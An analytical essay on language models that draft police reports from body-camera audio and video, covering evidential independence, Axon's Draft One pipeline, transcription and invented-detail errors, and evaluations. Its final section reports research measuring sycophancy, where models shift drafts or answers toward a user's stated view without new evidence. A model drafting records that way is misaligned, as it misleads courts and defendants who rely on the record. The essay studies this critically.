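# Language Models That Draft Police Reports and Other Official Records, and the Independence of the Record

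## What a police report is for, and what makes it independent evidence

A police report is an officer's written account of an incident such as a traffic stop, a burglary call or a shooting. Officers have written these accounts themselves for more than a century, but since 2024 some American police departments have used software to write the first draft. The best-known product is Draft One, made by Axon, which also dominates the market for body-worn cameras. Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's camera. A language model (software trained on large amounts of text to predict what is likely to come next) then turns the transcript into a first-person narrative, which the officer edits and signs. Other public bodies have begun to use language models in much the same way on notes, dictation and recorded interviews.

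Critics of these tools worry about errors, but another concern would remain even if the tools made none. Readers take a signed report to be the account of somebody who was there. If a model wrote the text from a recording and the officer agreed to it afterwards, the report may mostly repeat the recording and add little of the officer's own account.

### Who relies on a report

An officer usually writes the report within hours of the incident and with little training. Seawright, in *The Complex Work of a Simple Police Report, Part II*, found that a police academy in Arkansas gave 8 of its 430 hours to report writing. Readers also disagree about what they want from a report. A police chief told Seawright that grammar mattered because defence lawyers would attack the credibility of an officer who wrote badly. A defence lawyer said that grammar did not matter and that officers should just write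 down everything that happened.

Supervisors read reports partly to find officers who do not know, or do not respect, the limits on stops and searches. Writing a report may also affect the officer who writes it. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a white paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), points out that having to write down a reason for a frisk reminds an officer that the law requires one.

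The report goes from the supervisor to a prosecutor, who decides whether to bring charges and which ones. A judge may rely on it to decide whether the police had probable cause, the factual grounds that American law requires for an arrest, and whether the defendant should wait for trial in jail. The defence lawyer searches it for gaps and contradictions. Ferguson, in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*, says that more than 95 per cent of cases end in plea bargains, and that in low-level cases the report can also be the basis for the sentence and even for a later decision to revoke probation. When a case ends in a plea bargain, the report may never be checked against what happened.

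When a case does reach trial, months or years have often passed, and the officer rereads the report to refresh a faded memory before testifying. The report then becomes a source of the memory it was meant to preserve. Small details can change how a court rules. *AI-Generated Police Reports* (Green, 2025), a brief for a network of elected prosecutors, gives the example of an officer who sees drugs in plain view on top of a glove compartment. If the report puts them inside it, a court may rule a lawful search unlawful. In another of Green's examples, a car's owner refuses a search and a passenger urges the owner to allow it. If the report wrongly attributes consent to the owner, a court could uphold a search the owner never agreed to.

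Prosecutors often form firm views from the police report alone. In *Learning About Police Bias*, Harrington and Shaffer surveyed 203 prosecutors in North Carolina in 2020 and asked how often they were still uncertain about how serious the defendant's conduct was after reading the report. On average they were certain in about 58 per cent of cases, though individuals varied widely. Prosecutors with more years of exposure to body-worn cameras trusted reports less. In counties that had not yet adopted cameras, prosecutors who took reports at face value also had larger gaps in incarceration between Black defendants and others.

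Harrington and Shaffer found in interviews that footage almost always exists where police make an arrest, and that lawyers almost always watch it. These findings seem to conflict with the common claim that in minor cases the report is often the only account apart from the defendant's. Practice in North Carolina may be unusual, or the claim may be going out of date. Even so, reading the report first can influence how a viewer interprets the footage. Discover's *Even With Police Body Cam Footage, Witnesses Can Be Misled* describes an experiment in which volunteers watched an arrest and some also received a falsified report in which the man had a knife and had struck the officer. The footage supported neither claim, but the report still misled those who received it.

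In *Police Stories*, Anderson (2016) traced how appellate judges retell the officer's version of events in their statements of fact, often in the officer's own vocabulary and from the officer's point of view. In an extreme example, a 2008 dissent, Chief Justice John Roberts narrated a Philadelphia drug arrest in the style of a hard-boiled detective novel. Anderson's review was anecdotal and did not measure how common this is.

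### A stop at night

In an invented incident, an officer pulls over a car with a broken tail light late one evening and walks up to the driver's window. Her partner stays behind the car. She asks the driver for his licence, and the driver leans to his right. "He's reaching," she says aloud. At almost the same moment, he says that he is getting his licence. She pulls him out of the car and handcuffs him. Her chest camera has recorded both voices and much of the car door, but not his hand.

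Whether she acted lawfully depends heavily on what she perceived in that second or two. Under *Graham v. Connor*, a 1989 Supreme Court decision, courts judge an officer's use of force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight. Farber (2024) concludes from this in *Write Before You Watch* that a perception can legally justify an act even when the reality was quite different. So a court would want to know what the officer saw of the hand, where she thought it was going, and whether she heard what the driver said.

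The recording settles very little of this. It is good evidence that she spoke the words and some evidence that she believed them. Its only evidence about the position of the hand is her claim, made under stress, that he was reaching, and his competing claim. Anyone who wants to know more has to ask the people who were there.

### Three kinds of independence

A record is independent to the degree that it adds evidence of its own, rather than repeating another source or being shaped to fit another source or interest. People who argue about police reports use "independence" in at least three senses, which are useful to distinguish.

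One kind of independence is from the recording, meaning that the officer reports what she perceived, whether or not a camera caught it. Kathy Pezdek, a cognitive scientist, explained early and clearly why this matters in The Marshall Project's *Should Cops Get to Review the Video Before They Report?* (2015). An officer's memory and the footage are separate lines of evidence until the officer watches the footage. Pezdek proposed a test in which the officer and a randomly chosen civilian who was nowhere near the scene both watch the footage and are then interviewed. There is no reason to expect the officer's account to be better than the civilian's. Only the officer can offer the experience of having been there. If a jury later hears from an officer who has studied the video, the jurors may believe that two sources agree when the officer is repeating what the video shows.

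A report is independent of its author's interest when the author has not shaped it to justify their own actions. In the night stop, the officer has just used force on a man who may have been getting his licence. She has a reason to remember his movement as a threat, and that memory may be sincere. Farber uses the 2014 killing of Laquan McDonald in Chicago to show how far an account can depart from events. Officer Jason Van Dyke shot McDonald sixteen times. The video, which the city released only after a year of public pressure and a court order, conflicted with Van Dyke's version, and a jury later convicted him of second-degree murder. Prosecutors have interests too. Farber notes that a prosecutor may want an officer to watch the footage before writing the report so that the defence has fewer discrepancies to use.

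Witnesses can also be independent of each other. If the partner behind the car writes down what he saw without having read or heard her version, both his agreement and his disagreement are useful evidence about her version. If they agreed on a story in the patrol car first, their two reports amount to one account. For the same reason, police officers are trained not to tell one witness what another has said.

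An account can meet one of these criteria and fail the others. If an officer makes up a claim that a suspect reached for something, without watching any video, the account is fully independent of the recording but worthless in every other respect. Pezdek's civilian has no stake in the outcome, but the civilian's account adds nothing to the footage.

None of the three is the same as accuracy. Pezdek accepts that watching the footage makes an officer's report more accurate, and objects to it all the same. A small calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose the dispute is whether a driver agreed to a search, and the recording is muffled. Call the claim that he agreed H, the recording R and the officer's account A. The weight of the two together is a product:

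P(R | H) / P(R | not H) × P(A | R, H) / P(A | R, not H)

Say the recording is three times as likely to sound the way it does if he agreed as if he did not. Say the same holds for the officer's memory, which she wrote down before she heard the recording, and that the errors in the two have nothing to do with each other. Both factors are then three, and the evidence favours agreement by nine to one. Now replace her memory with a summary of the recording. Given the recording, the summary would read the same whether he agreed or not, so the right-hand factor drops to one and the total stays at three to one. The summary may be perfectly accurate. It may even be better written and more complete than what the officer would have produced. A reader who takes it for her memory will still multiply by three where he should multiply by one. (Real accounts fall somewhere between these extremes, since an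 officer who has read a summary still remembers some things of her own.)

Some of the disagreement over accuracy is about which facts a report has to match. Upturn's *The Illusion of Accuracy*, a report on body-worn cameras, argues that unrestricted review of footage makes officers' reports less accurate. This can be consistent with Pezdek, although the two seem to contradict each other. A report that an officer corrects against the video will match the video better but may match her perception worse, and in a dispute over force the court is trying to establish what she perceived.

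Neutrality is also different from independence. A model could describe the night stop in calm, balanced language and give each speaker a sentence, but add no evidence about the hand. The officer's own report might contain the only first-hand description of it, even if the report is indignant and one-sided.

### The case that machine drafts weaken the report

Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, made the first extended argument on this subject in a 2025 law review article, *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*. Ferguson starts with the report's role in small cases, where it shapes everything and is rarely tested at trial. The report has authority because someone who was present chose what to include and how to word it, and has to answer for those choices.

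Drafting software makes many of the choices an officer would otherwise make in writing a report. Resch writes in *Generative Suspicion*, a summary of Ferguson's article for defence lawyers, that the vendor instructs the model to replace some words with "more objective" ones, so the record may omit language people actually used at the scene. The order of events is another choice, and it can decide whether a search was lawful. A model may also add details typical of a given kind of incident, which can hide a lack of probable cause. The officer reviews choices somebody else has made, under rules hidden in the vendor's code. Ferguson concludes that the suspicion courts rely on, which used to rest on an officer's narrative, now rests partly on text a model generated.

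Authorship seems to matter most here, because it involves both responsibility for the account and knowledge of what happened. An officer who signs a machine-drafted report largely keeps the responsibility. Green cites a warning from the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which refuses machine-drafted narratives, that an officer who certifies a report with factual errors could end up on its list of witnesses whose testimony it cannot rely on. But a signature does not replace the knowledge gained by writing. Someone who writes an account from scratch has to work out the order of events and notices what she does not remember, while someone who reads a draft can skip that work. Experiments are needed to show whether the loss is large.

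Ferguson also argues that paperwork restrains police power, a point Mary Fan highlights in a review of the article for Jotwell. Because writing reports is tedious, officers have a reason not to make marginal arrests, and software that removes the tedium would remove that reason. This argument depends on the software saving time. The first randomised trial, which Stanley cites, took place in a single department and found that officers with the software finished their reports no faster than the others. That evidence suggests that paperwork still discourages marginal arrests, though officers might make more of them if the work merely feels easier.

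Stanley's white paper puts the evidential argument more directly. It runs roughly like this:

1. A record should draw on as many independent sources as possible.
2. The camera and the officer miss different things. What a camera shows depends on its angle, the light, the placement of the microphone and the moment somebody switched it on. The officer had five senses and an impression of whether the driver was hostile or frightened.
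3. Memory is malleable, and later information can overwrite it, so the officer should give an account before meeting any other version.
4. A draft that software makes from the recording is another version of the recording.
5. An officer who starts from that draft therefore adds little of her own and may come away with an altered memory.

What is left, in Stanley's words, is one piece of evidence "plus a derivative summary of it".

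Most people will accept the point about sources. The point about what cameras miss is well supported. The US Department of Justice's *Officer Review of Body-Worn Camera Recordings After an Incident* lists the ways a chest camera fails: the officer's own arms block it when she raises a weapon, it points where her body faces even when she turns her head, and it makes people in front of it look larger than they would at eye level. Researchers have spent decades studying how later information affects memory.

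A finished report contains more than the recording, because Draft One works from sound alone and the officer must supply anything she saw but did not say. The software also leaves marked blanks for some details that she must fill in. Her additions preserve some of the report's value, but a reader can't tell from the text of a signed report which sentences came from the officer's memory and which came from the transcript. If the report on the night stop contains the sentence "the driver reached toward the centre console", she may have seen it, or the model may have elaborated on two words she shouted. Criminal Legal News' *AI-Generated Police Reports Must Have Guardrails* raises the same doubt about an officer who shouts that a suspect has a gun. The draft might state that the officer saw a weapon, or only that the officer said the suspect had one.

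Stanley also describes how a draft can hurt the defendant by being too complete. For example, a passenger in the stopped car might mutter something about a knife, too quietly for the officer to hear. The microphone picks it up, the transcript includes it, and the draft places it before the search. The report then matches the recording but seems to give the officer a ground for the search that she did not have when she acted.

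The ACLU has since hardened its position, calling the problems of evidence and contaminated memory "not even theoretically solvable" in a 2026 post. That seems right for drafts that an officer reads before giving her own account. But it is hard to reconcile with Stanley's suggestion, at the end of the paper, that officers could speak their accounts aloud and have a computer transcribe and tidy them, with the audio preserved. Stanley's argument applies only when the machine's version comes before the witness's.

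### How independent were reports before?

The comparison so far has been between machine drafts and reports that an officer writes alone, honestly searching her memory. The best reply to Ferguson and the ACLU is that officers have seldom written reports that way.

Many police reports are boilerplate. Fan observes that lawyers were reading near-identical narratives long before Draft One, because officers copied an old report and changed the names and dates. Ferguson concedes that much report writing consists of filling in forms with drop-down menus, and mentions a department that had trouble telling which of its reports involved the software. Stock phrases can also mislead. A prosecutor told Harrington and Shaffer about an officer who had justified a search by citing the suspect's "furtive movements", but the footage showed a man who "was just sitting there". Another prosecutor had learned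 to distrust the statement that officers had "assisted" a defendant to the ground, and to picture three of them bringing him down. Anderson counted more than 1,859 exonerations in the United States between 1989 and 2016, and in many of them the police account had turned out to be incomplete or untruthful.

Officers could also generally watch the recording before they wrote their reports. Farber reports that most of the largest American departments with body-worn cameras allow this in most circumstances. For the most serious incidents, such as shootings, the Department of Justice cites a 2023 survey of 156 agencies, in which the share that let officers watch before making a statement had fallen over ten years from about 92 per cent to 56 per cent. Anderson, Jones and Strange (2025), in *Body-Worn Camera Versus Officer Reports*, note that some officers want to see the footage first because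 they fear inconsistencies between it and their reports. Arif Alikhan, a former policy director at the Los Angeles Police Department whom the Department of Justice quotes, regards the footage as another memory aid of a kind that investigators have used for decades. Officers who shared a scene can also talk it over before writing, with or without a camera.

A machine draft tied to a recording could well be more independent of the officer's interest than a report she writes herself, at least for things that people said out loud. In the night stop, an officer who writes alone and wants the driver's reach to look threatening can leave out that he said he was getting his licence. The transcript that the software works from includes his words. If they appear in the draft, she has to delete them, which is a more deliberate act than never writing them down.

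The strength of this reply depends on how free the recording is of the officer's interest, and it is less free than it looks because her own voice is on it. Resch reports that Axon's guide tells officers to "narrate out loud" during encounters so that the transcript will be complete. An officer who follows this advice is composing her report during the incident, and she can use the narration to justify herself. If she shouts "He's reaching," the same words will go into the transcript whether or not she is honestly warning her partner. The partner's microphone may also pick up the shout, so two drafts from two cameras could each include a reach that only one person claimed to see.

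It is also odd to use the faults in human reports as an argument for drafting from the footage. Prosecutors in North Carolina learned to distrust "furtive movements" because they could compare an officer's words with a video and see that the two did not match. That check needs an account that can differ from the recording. The Department of Justice expects honest differences too. An officer may report three shots where the footage shows six, because stress distorts perception. Pezdek goes as far as to say that an account that matches the video too well should raise questions about where the memory came from. A report that began as a transcript will tend to match the sound on the recording whether the officer remembers the stop well, remembers it badly or is being dishonest, so a reader loses one way of telling these apart.

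Drafting software weakens cross-examination in a similar way. A lawyer can ask an officer who wrote "furtive movements" what the man did with his hands, and a poor answer is informative. If the software chose the phrase, the officer can say, perhaps truthfully, that it wasn't hers and that she missed it when she checked the draft.

The poor state of ordinary reports therefore weakens the claim that machine drafts always destroy something valuable. In a department where officers paste in old text after watching the video, reports have little independence to lose, but that doesn't mean machine drafts add any. Any lawyer could already get the driver's words from the recording, but not the officer's view of his hand. The most anyone can do is ask her what she saw before she reads a draft in which he is reaching.

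## From recording to draft: how the software works and where content is lost or added

How a reach gets into a draft depends on the steps between the camera and the officer's screen. These steps are easiest to follow for Draft One because Axon publishes a detailed user guide for it. When Axon launched the product in April 2024, it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, according to 404 Media's *Here Is What Axon’s Bodycam Report Writing AI Looks Like*. Axon built the system so that it can switch models, and a draft from 2026 may well come from a newer one.

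No recent national count of users seems to exist. Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues' *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), a paper mostly by Axon employees (ASR is automatic speech recognition), reports that 326 agencies were piloting the system. That was under 2 per cent of the more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States, a figure given in the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. Local reporting since then suggests steady growth. KSL's *AI revolution*, which drew on a survey of Utah's 25 largest police agencies, named four that were trying Draft One. In Michigan, "a small but growing number" of departments were using such software in September, according to KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026), and Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts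 of officers’ reports* (2026) linked the interest there to staff shortages. But the sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, declined to buy Draft One after six deputies tried it for 90 days, according to The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025).

### From the camera to the transcript

When an officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and Axon's software transcribes it. About five minutes later, the officer can request a draft. The digital-rights group EFF points out that Draft One does not process the video. Anything silent, such as the smell of alcohol or a nod in answer to "Can I look in the car?", is therefore lost before the language model starts.

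Axon advises officers to narrate aloud and to repeat back what people tell them, because the camera "always hears your words best" (*Draft One User Guide*, May 2026). This makes the transcript more complete, but the added words are all the officer's. If a driver mumbles "I guess" and the officer answers "So you're fine with that," the clearest evidence of the driver's consent is the officer's statement.

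The same goes for translation. The guide lists English as the only supported language and asks officers who can translate to do so aloud. But Axon's 2025 product card, *Draft One*, advertises support for mixed English and Spanish audio, so it is unclear which languages the software supports. KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026) reports that body cameras in Heber City, Utah, now translate aloud during traffic stops. A transcript of such a stop could attribute to the driver English words that a machine chose.

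Speech recognition adds errors of its own. Kulkarni and colleagues name traffic, radio chatter and people talking at once as common causes. Engineers usually score a recogniser by its word error rate:

word error rate = (words substituted + words dropped + words inserted) / words actually spoken

The error rate weights every word equally. If the software drops "not" from "I do not consent" in a 1,500-word transcript, the rate rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

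The software also has to identify who is speaking, and it can do this badly even when it transcribes the words accurately. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested four research systems on British body-camera footage. The best system got only 5.7 per cent of the words wrong, but it mislabelled or missed 27.7 per cent of utterances when it had to identify each speaker as an officer, a member of the public or somebody else. None of the four was a police product, and Draft One's error rate could be higher or lower.

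Speaker errors can change how many witnesses a report appears to have. If the software attributes "He's reaching" in the night stop to the partner behind the car, the draft may state that a second officer warned her about the driver's hand. The partner would then appear to corroborate her account, though he said nothing.

Speech recognisers tend to do worse with some people's speech than with others'. The Federation of American Scientists memo mentions accents and African-American vernacular. Axon tested Draft One for racial bias and, as quoted in The Park Record, found no significant difference in "Completeness, Consistency or Word Choice Severity". These measures do not count misheard words. Axon said in April 2024 that it would publish a more detailed report on the tests, but the newspaper could not find one.

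### The officer who became a frog

The software's best-known failure came from background sound. Sergeant Rick Keel of the Heber City police told FOX 13 News that a draft described an officer turning into a frog, because the camera had picked up Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the room (*Ribbit ribbit! Artificial Intelligence programs used by Heber City police claim officer*). The station identified the software as Draft One. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) dated the draft to December 2025 and helped spread the story nationally in January.

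There is some doubt about where it happened. In late October 2025, Heber City's police chief, Parker Sever, told the city council a very similar story that he had heard from a son-in-law in the West Jordan police. In that version, the film was a "Harry Potter" movie and the draft also included a magic book that granted wishes. Heber City did not begin its own trial until early November, according to The Park Record. Either two departments had very similar accidents, or one department's story was later attributed to the other.

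The mechanism is believable in both versions. A recogniser writes down speech, and film dialogue looks like any other line in a transcript. Anyone reviewing the report would remove the frog, but a crime drama on the same television could have added a threat or a gun to it. The invented part was written in the same style as the rest, and Sever remembered thinking, before he got to the frog, "this really looks like an officer wrote it."

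### From the transcript to the draft

To start a draft, the officer chooses one or more recordings. Axon marks those with poor sound as "File not recommended". A department can also let her use other officers' footage, and several transcripts can go into a single narrative. This affects whether two officers are independent witnesses, because her first-person report may include a remark that only her partner's microphone picked up.

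She then enters the type of incident, the level of any charge, and whether she made an arrest. By default, Draft One does not draft reports on felonies or arrests, according to the March edition of Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), though a department can lift either restriction. The list of incident types has no entry for the use of force. If the officer in the night stop takes the handcuffs off after a minute and sends the driver away with a ticket, the software would class this as a traffic incident with a minor charge and no arrest. The default settings would then allow a draft, even though the use of force is the part a court would be most likely to examine.

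Kulkarni and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these entries are not used to write the draft, because they wanted it to reflect only the transcript and avoid conclusions about the suspect. That separation may have weakened since. According to the May 2026 guide, in departments that also use Axon's records software, Draft One includes whatever the officer has already entered elsewhere in the report, and Axon recommends that she fill in every field first. If one of those fields names the offence, the model could receive her opinion of what the driver did before it starts writing.

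The officer then sees a screen for additional details, where the software suggests points she might want to add, based on the transcript. She can respond to these or type and dictate notes of her own, which Axon describes as "an informal memo for your eyes only". She can mention the smell of alcohol, for example, or the movement of a hand. The model then rewrites her notes and adds them to the draft, and the system does not store her original wording.

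The transcript and notes go to the language model together with a prompt, a fixed set of instructions that Axon wrote. Kulkarni and colleagues say the prompt is detailed and covers quality and safety, but they do not print it. Under one instruction, according to Axon, the draft omits details missing from the transcript and notes their absence so that the officer can supply them. Resch reported another instruction, to prefer "more objective" words, which could easily remove profanity. If an officer screams an obscenity at a driver and the draft records "loud verbal commands", a reader loses evidence about the officer's state of mind, and perhaps about why the driver was slow to obey.

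Axon's product card also promises that "Creativity is turned off". Axon does not explain the phrase there, but it probably refers to a setting called temperature. A language model gives every possible next word a score, z, and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula in which T is the temperature:

P(word i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At a high temperature, the model sometimes picks unlikely words. As the temperature approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring word every time, so the same input gives nearly the same draft. This makes the model predictable but doesn't tie it to the evidence. If "toward the centre console" is the likeliest way for a police report to continue after "the driver reached", a model at zero temperature will write those words whether or not anyone saw the driver reach that way.

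Models do add plausible details like this. In a 2025 project at Carnegie Mellon University, described in the Federation of American Scientists memo, researchers produced police reports with three kinds of generative AI. In an assault case, the input stated that the victim did not go to a medical facility but did not include a reason. The report stated that the victim had refused to go. The input was correct, so noise cannot explain the error. The model seems to have supplied the usual reason. A refusal could affect how a jury judges the injury. The memo also quotes prosecutors in King County, Washington, on an "otherwise excellent" report that mentioned an officer who had never been at the scene.

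A draft also has to leave things out. Draft One's standard length is 300 to 500 words, with a short version of about 200 and a long one of up to 800. People in conversation speak roughly 150 words a minute, so a ten-minute stop with little silence might produce 1,500 words, about twice the maximum length of the long draft. The model selects what to omit, and an officer can press a button marked "Shorter" to make it omit more.

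When the model detects that information is missing, it writes a bracketed placeholder beginning with INSERT. In *Reporting Live*, a trade-press interview, an Axon representative described these placeholders as both a cue to add information and a check that the officer has proofread the draft. The officer cannot submit the report while a placeholder remains, but she can delete it without supplying the information. The model also cannot mark gaps it doesn't detect. If the driver nodded and nobody remarked on it, for example, nothing in the transcript would prompt a placeholder.

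### Editing and signing

The officer now edits the draft with the transcript beside it. A department can require her to change at least 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the words, and moving words counts as changing them. The department can also have the software insert absurd sentences for her to remove, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels. These measures may not lead officers to catch real mistakes.

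Users can check a draft against the recording only if their account allows it. Axon's March guide introduced a permission to view video and hear audio, which is off by default for new roles. Users without this permission can still read transcripts and generate drafts from them, but they cannot find out whether a strange line came from the driver or the radio.

At the end, the officer types her name under a statement. In Axon's default wording, which departments can change, she affirms that the report is "an accurate representation of my recollection". That wording is a little odd for a text that began as a transcript, since she may be affirming as her recollection things she did not notice at the time. If she copies the draft into another company's records system, she can copy up to half of it in small pieces before the software requires a signature.

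### The night stop as a draft

Suppose the recogniser gets every word of the night stop right and gives each to the correct speaker. The transcript has the officer telling the driver that his tail light is out and asking for his licence. It has her words "He's reaching" and his words "I'm getting my licence", almost on top of each other. It ends with her orders to get out and put his hands behind his back. She adds no notes. An invented but realistic draft might read like this, with bold type for whatever the transcript does not support:

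> I stopped the vehicle for a broken tail light, **approached the driver's window** and asked the driver for his licence. The driver **reached toward the centre console**. I ordered him out of the vehicle. The driver **then** stated that he was getting his licence. I **removed him from the vehicle and placed him in handcuffs for officer safety**. [INSERT: description of driver]

Some of the bold words are true. She did walk to the window, pull him out and handcuff him, and the model could infer this from her orders. But "for officer safety" gives her a legally significant motive that she never mentioned. The model also invented the console, since the transcript supports only the statement that she said he was reaching.

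The word "then" may do the most damage, because the two spoke at nearly the same moment and a written account has to put one sentence before the other. In this order, the driver explains himself only after she has told him to get out, so his words sound like an excuse. If his sentence came first, she would seem to have ignored him. An officer reading quickly could accept either version, and a word error rate would not reflect the difference.

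The draft also puts its placeholder in the wrong place, on the driver's appearance, which is easy to fill in and hardly matters. A more careful draft would have quoted the officer's words and left a placeholder for her to describe what she saw him do, since that is the disputed point and she is the only person who might know.

### How Axon's researchers tested the system

Kulkarni and colleagues did not measure how often noise in a transcript leads to a false statement in a draft, although the system's stated purpose is to write good drafts from noisy transcripts. They report that users gave the drafts an average rating of 4.46 out of 5 and believed the software saved them time. They also ran a double-blind comparison in which 24 experts, chosen for their background in law enforcement equity and inclusion, judged 113 pairs of reports written with and without the software.

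The assisted reports scored higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75). Differences in completeness, neutrality and objectivity were small, and the researchers describe the two groups as comparable. The evidence for the gains in terminology and coherence is modest, because neither would be statistically significant (p = 0.033 and 0.019) after a strict correction for testing five qualities at once.

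A bigger problem is that the experts judged the text, and Kulkarni and colleagues do not report that anyone compared a report with its recording. An expert who read the draft above would probably find it coherent, and more coherent than an accurate account of two people talking over each other. The study is reasonable evidence that assisted reports read at least as well as ordinary ones, but it does not show whether they are as accurate.

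### Typed facts, interviews and public chatbots

Other products start from the officer's account instead of the recording. In some, she types the relevant facts and the model turns them into a narrative. In others, the software asks her questions aloud and writes up her answers. Both methods avoid errors caused by misheard speech or a television in the background of a recording. They also let her report what she saw and smelled, but every fact the model receives has to come from her memory. Without a transcript of the encounter, these methods lose a check on an officer who leaves out what a driver said.

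Draft One can also work this way, with an officer describing the incident in her own words instead of using the recordings. This comes close to Stanley's suggestion of dictated accounts with preserved audio, but Axon's system keeps neither the narration nor the typed notes. Another weakness of the interview method is that the software's questions influence what the officer includes in the account.

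Some officers use free public chatbots, with or without their department's approval. The main concern in the Federation of American Scientists memo is confidentiality, because companies may train their models on what people type into free services. The drafts are also harder to judge, because an officer can paste in notes and ask for a professional police report without getting a vendor's placeholders or having to sign anything. The officer's chief may not know that software was used, and this use would not show up in any count of agencies that have bought a product.

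### What video adds

Code Four is a start-up that two 19-year-olds founded in 2025 after leaving the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its software drafts reports from body-camera audio and video. Heber City tried it alongside Axon's Draft One, with weekend officers using Code Four and some weekday officers using Draft One. Sever put the cost of Code Four at $6,000 to $8,000 a year, against about $30,000 for Draft One, and he could buy Code Four without asking the city council. By December 2025 the department was leaning towards Code Four. In May 2026 KPCW reported that officers were generating reports from camera footage, but it did not name the product.

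Video can fill some of the gaps in the audio by showing a nod, a shove, or a knife on a seat, or by confirming that handcuffs went on. When FOX 13 News watched Keel demonstrate Code Four on a mock traffic stop, the report included timestamps, which make it much easier to check a sentence against the footage. But the software also tracks people's tone and sentiment. A report that a driver was "agitated" is an interpretation, and readers may mistake it for a measurement if it comes from software. David Ferguson, who directs Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers (not the law professor of the same surname), told The Park Record that such systems can have trouble reading the faces of people from minorities.

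Mustafa and Husain believe theirs is the first evaluation of models that analyse body-camera video itself. They collected 118 minutes of public video, in 27 recordings from 16 British police forces, and removed captions and studio footage. Each system had to transcribe the speech and list events of 16 kinds, such as a handcuffing or a roadside search, with start and end times. GPT-5 then put the outputs into a common format without access to the recordings. Another AI model judged whether the recording supported each event. Its judgments matched those of human annotators on 96 of 100 sampled events.

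| System | Words wrong | Utterances with wrong speaker, or missed | Reported events without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own hybrid | 5.7% | 27.7% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.9% | 30.8% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 12.5% | 36.2% | 21.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 13.7% | 47.6% | 29.5% |

Even for the best system, the footage did not clearly support about one in seven reported events. The judge counted partly supported and uncertain events as unsupported, so some of these were doubtful rather than invented. The systems also missed some events and got the type or timing of others wrong. The best system scored 63 out of 100 on a combined measure of finding real events and avoiding false ones. In three recordings full of shouting or crowd noise, its score fell to about 50 and the weakest system's fell to 38. People are also likely to dispute what happened during an arrest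 in a noisy crowd.

These rates do not measure the error rates of any police product. Most of the footage came from news outlets, which favour dramatic incidents, and the models may have been trained on the same videos. Human annotators corrected a list of events that other models had generated, so they may have overlooked events those models missed. Gemini 3.1 Pro dates from February 2026, and newer models may do better. Still, nobody appears to have published a comparable test of Code Four or Draft One.

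The study also doesn't show how much video improves on sound alone. Mustafa and Husain ran their system with and without its audio component. Adding sound to the pictures raised the combined score from 56.5 to 63.1, but the share of unsupported events fell only slightly, from 13.9 to 13.6 per cent. They did not compare sound alone with sound plus pictures, which is the comparison a department choosing between Code Four and Draft One would want.

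In the night stop, video would support several of the bold words. The footage could show the officer at the window and the driver getting out of the car, and a system could cite the timestamp of each. The driver's hand was never in frame. If the camera caught his shoulder dipping, a model could only infer what his hand was doing from that movement and the officer's shout. Both are consistent with him reaching for a weapon or getting his licence out of the console.

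## Sycophancy: when a model adopts the account of the person it writes for

When a recording fits two versions of the same movement, the model writing the draft has to choose one or leave the question open. The officer was at the window, so her account may be real evidence for her version. But language models also tend to shift their output towards a user's stated view when the user has added no new evidence, which researchers call sycophancy.

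Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, object to the word "sycophantic" because a sycophant flatters people to gain something, and they argue that a model has nothing to gain. They prefer "complacent", which places the responsibility on the developers who rewarded agreement. They are probably right about motives, but the usual measurements compare a model's outputs and don't depend on motives.

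### Measuring sycophancy

The definition suggests a test. Researchers give a model the same facts twice, once with a user who takes one view and once with a user who takes the opposite view. If the outputs differ, the user's view made the difference. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turned this test into a score:

S = log₁₀ [ (P(answer | user favours it) + τ) / (P(answer | user opposes it) + τ) ]

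Each P is the share of questions on which the model gives a particular answer, and τ, set to one millionth, prevents division by zero.

Suppose researchers collect transcripts of 100 traffic stops and ask a model whether each driver threatened the officer. When a supervisor who was never at the scene adds "I'm certain he did", the model answers yes for 60 stops. When the supervisor instead adds "I'm certain he didn't", it answers yes for 15. The ratio is four, so the score is log₁₀ 4, or about 0.6. A model that ignored the supervisor would score zero, and a score of one means a tenfold difference. Because the score depends on a ratio, a model that went from one yes to four would also score 0.6, even though the supervisor would have changed only three answers.

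Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on 500 moral conflicts from an internet forum, 500 pairs of answers to compare, and 500 debate questions. Most scores were positive, though Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned slightly against the user on the debate questions. On the moral conflicts, average scores ran from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, which correspond to ratios of about 1.3 and 3.3. Mistral's highest score was 5.97, just below the formula's ceiling of 6. With 500 items, a score that high means the model never gave the answer when the user opposed it, and a few such results can dominate an average.

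Scores generally rose with how certain the user sounded, and remarks phrased as commands had the most consistent effect. For *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 models and also found that confidence mattered. The most damaging phrasing was "we think", which cut average accuracy by 29 percentage points when the suggested answer was wrong. It made very little difference whether the user claimed to be an expert. The researchers suspect this is partly because their questions had definite answers, while earlier studies that found an effect of authority included questions open to dispute. A disputed traffic stop is closer to the questions in those earlier studies.

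The test is easy to apply to the supervisor, whose remark contains no evidence. An officer's remarks are harder to classify because she is a witness. The draft should change if she types that she saw the driver's hand go into the console. But if she types that he was obviously up to something, she has given only her opinion of him, and the draft's account of his actions should stay the same. Real notes will often mix observation and opinion, so a test of drafting software would have to separate them.

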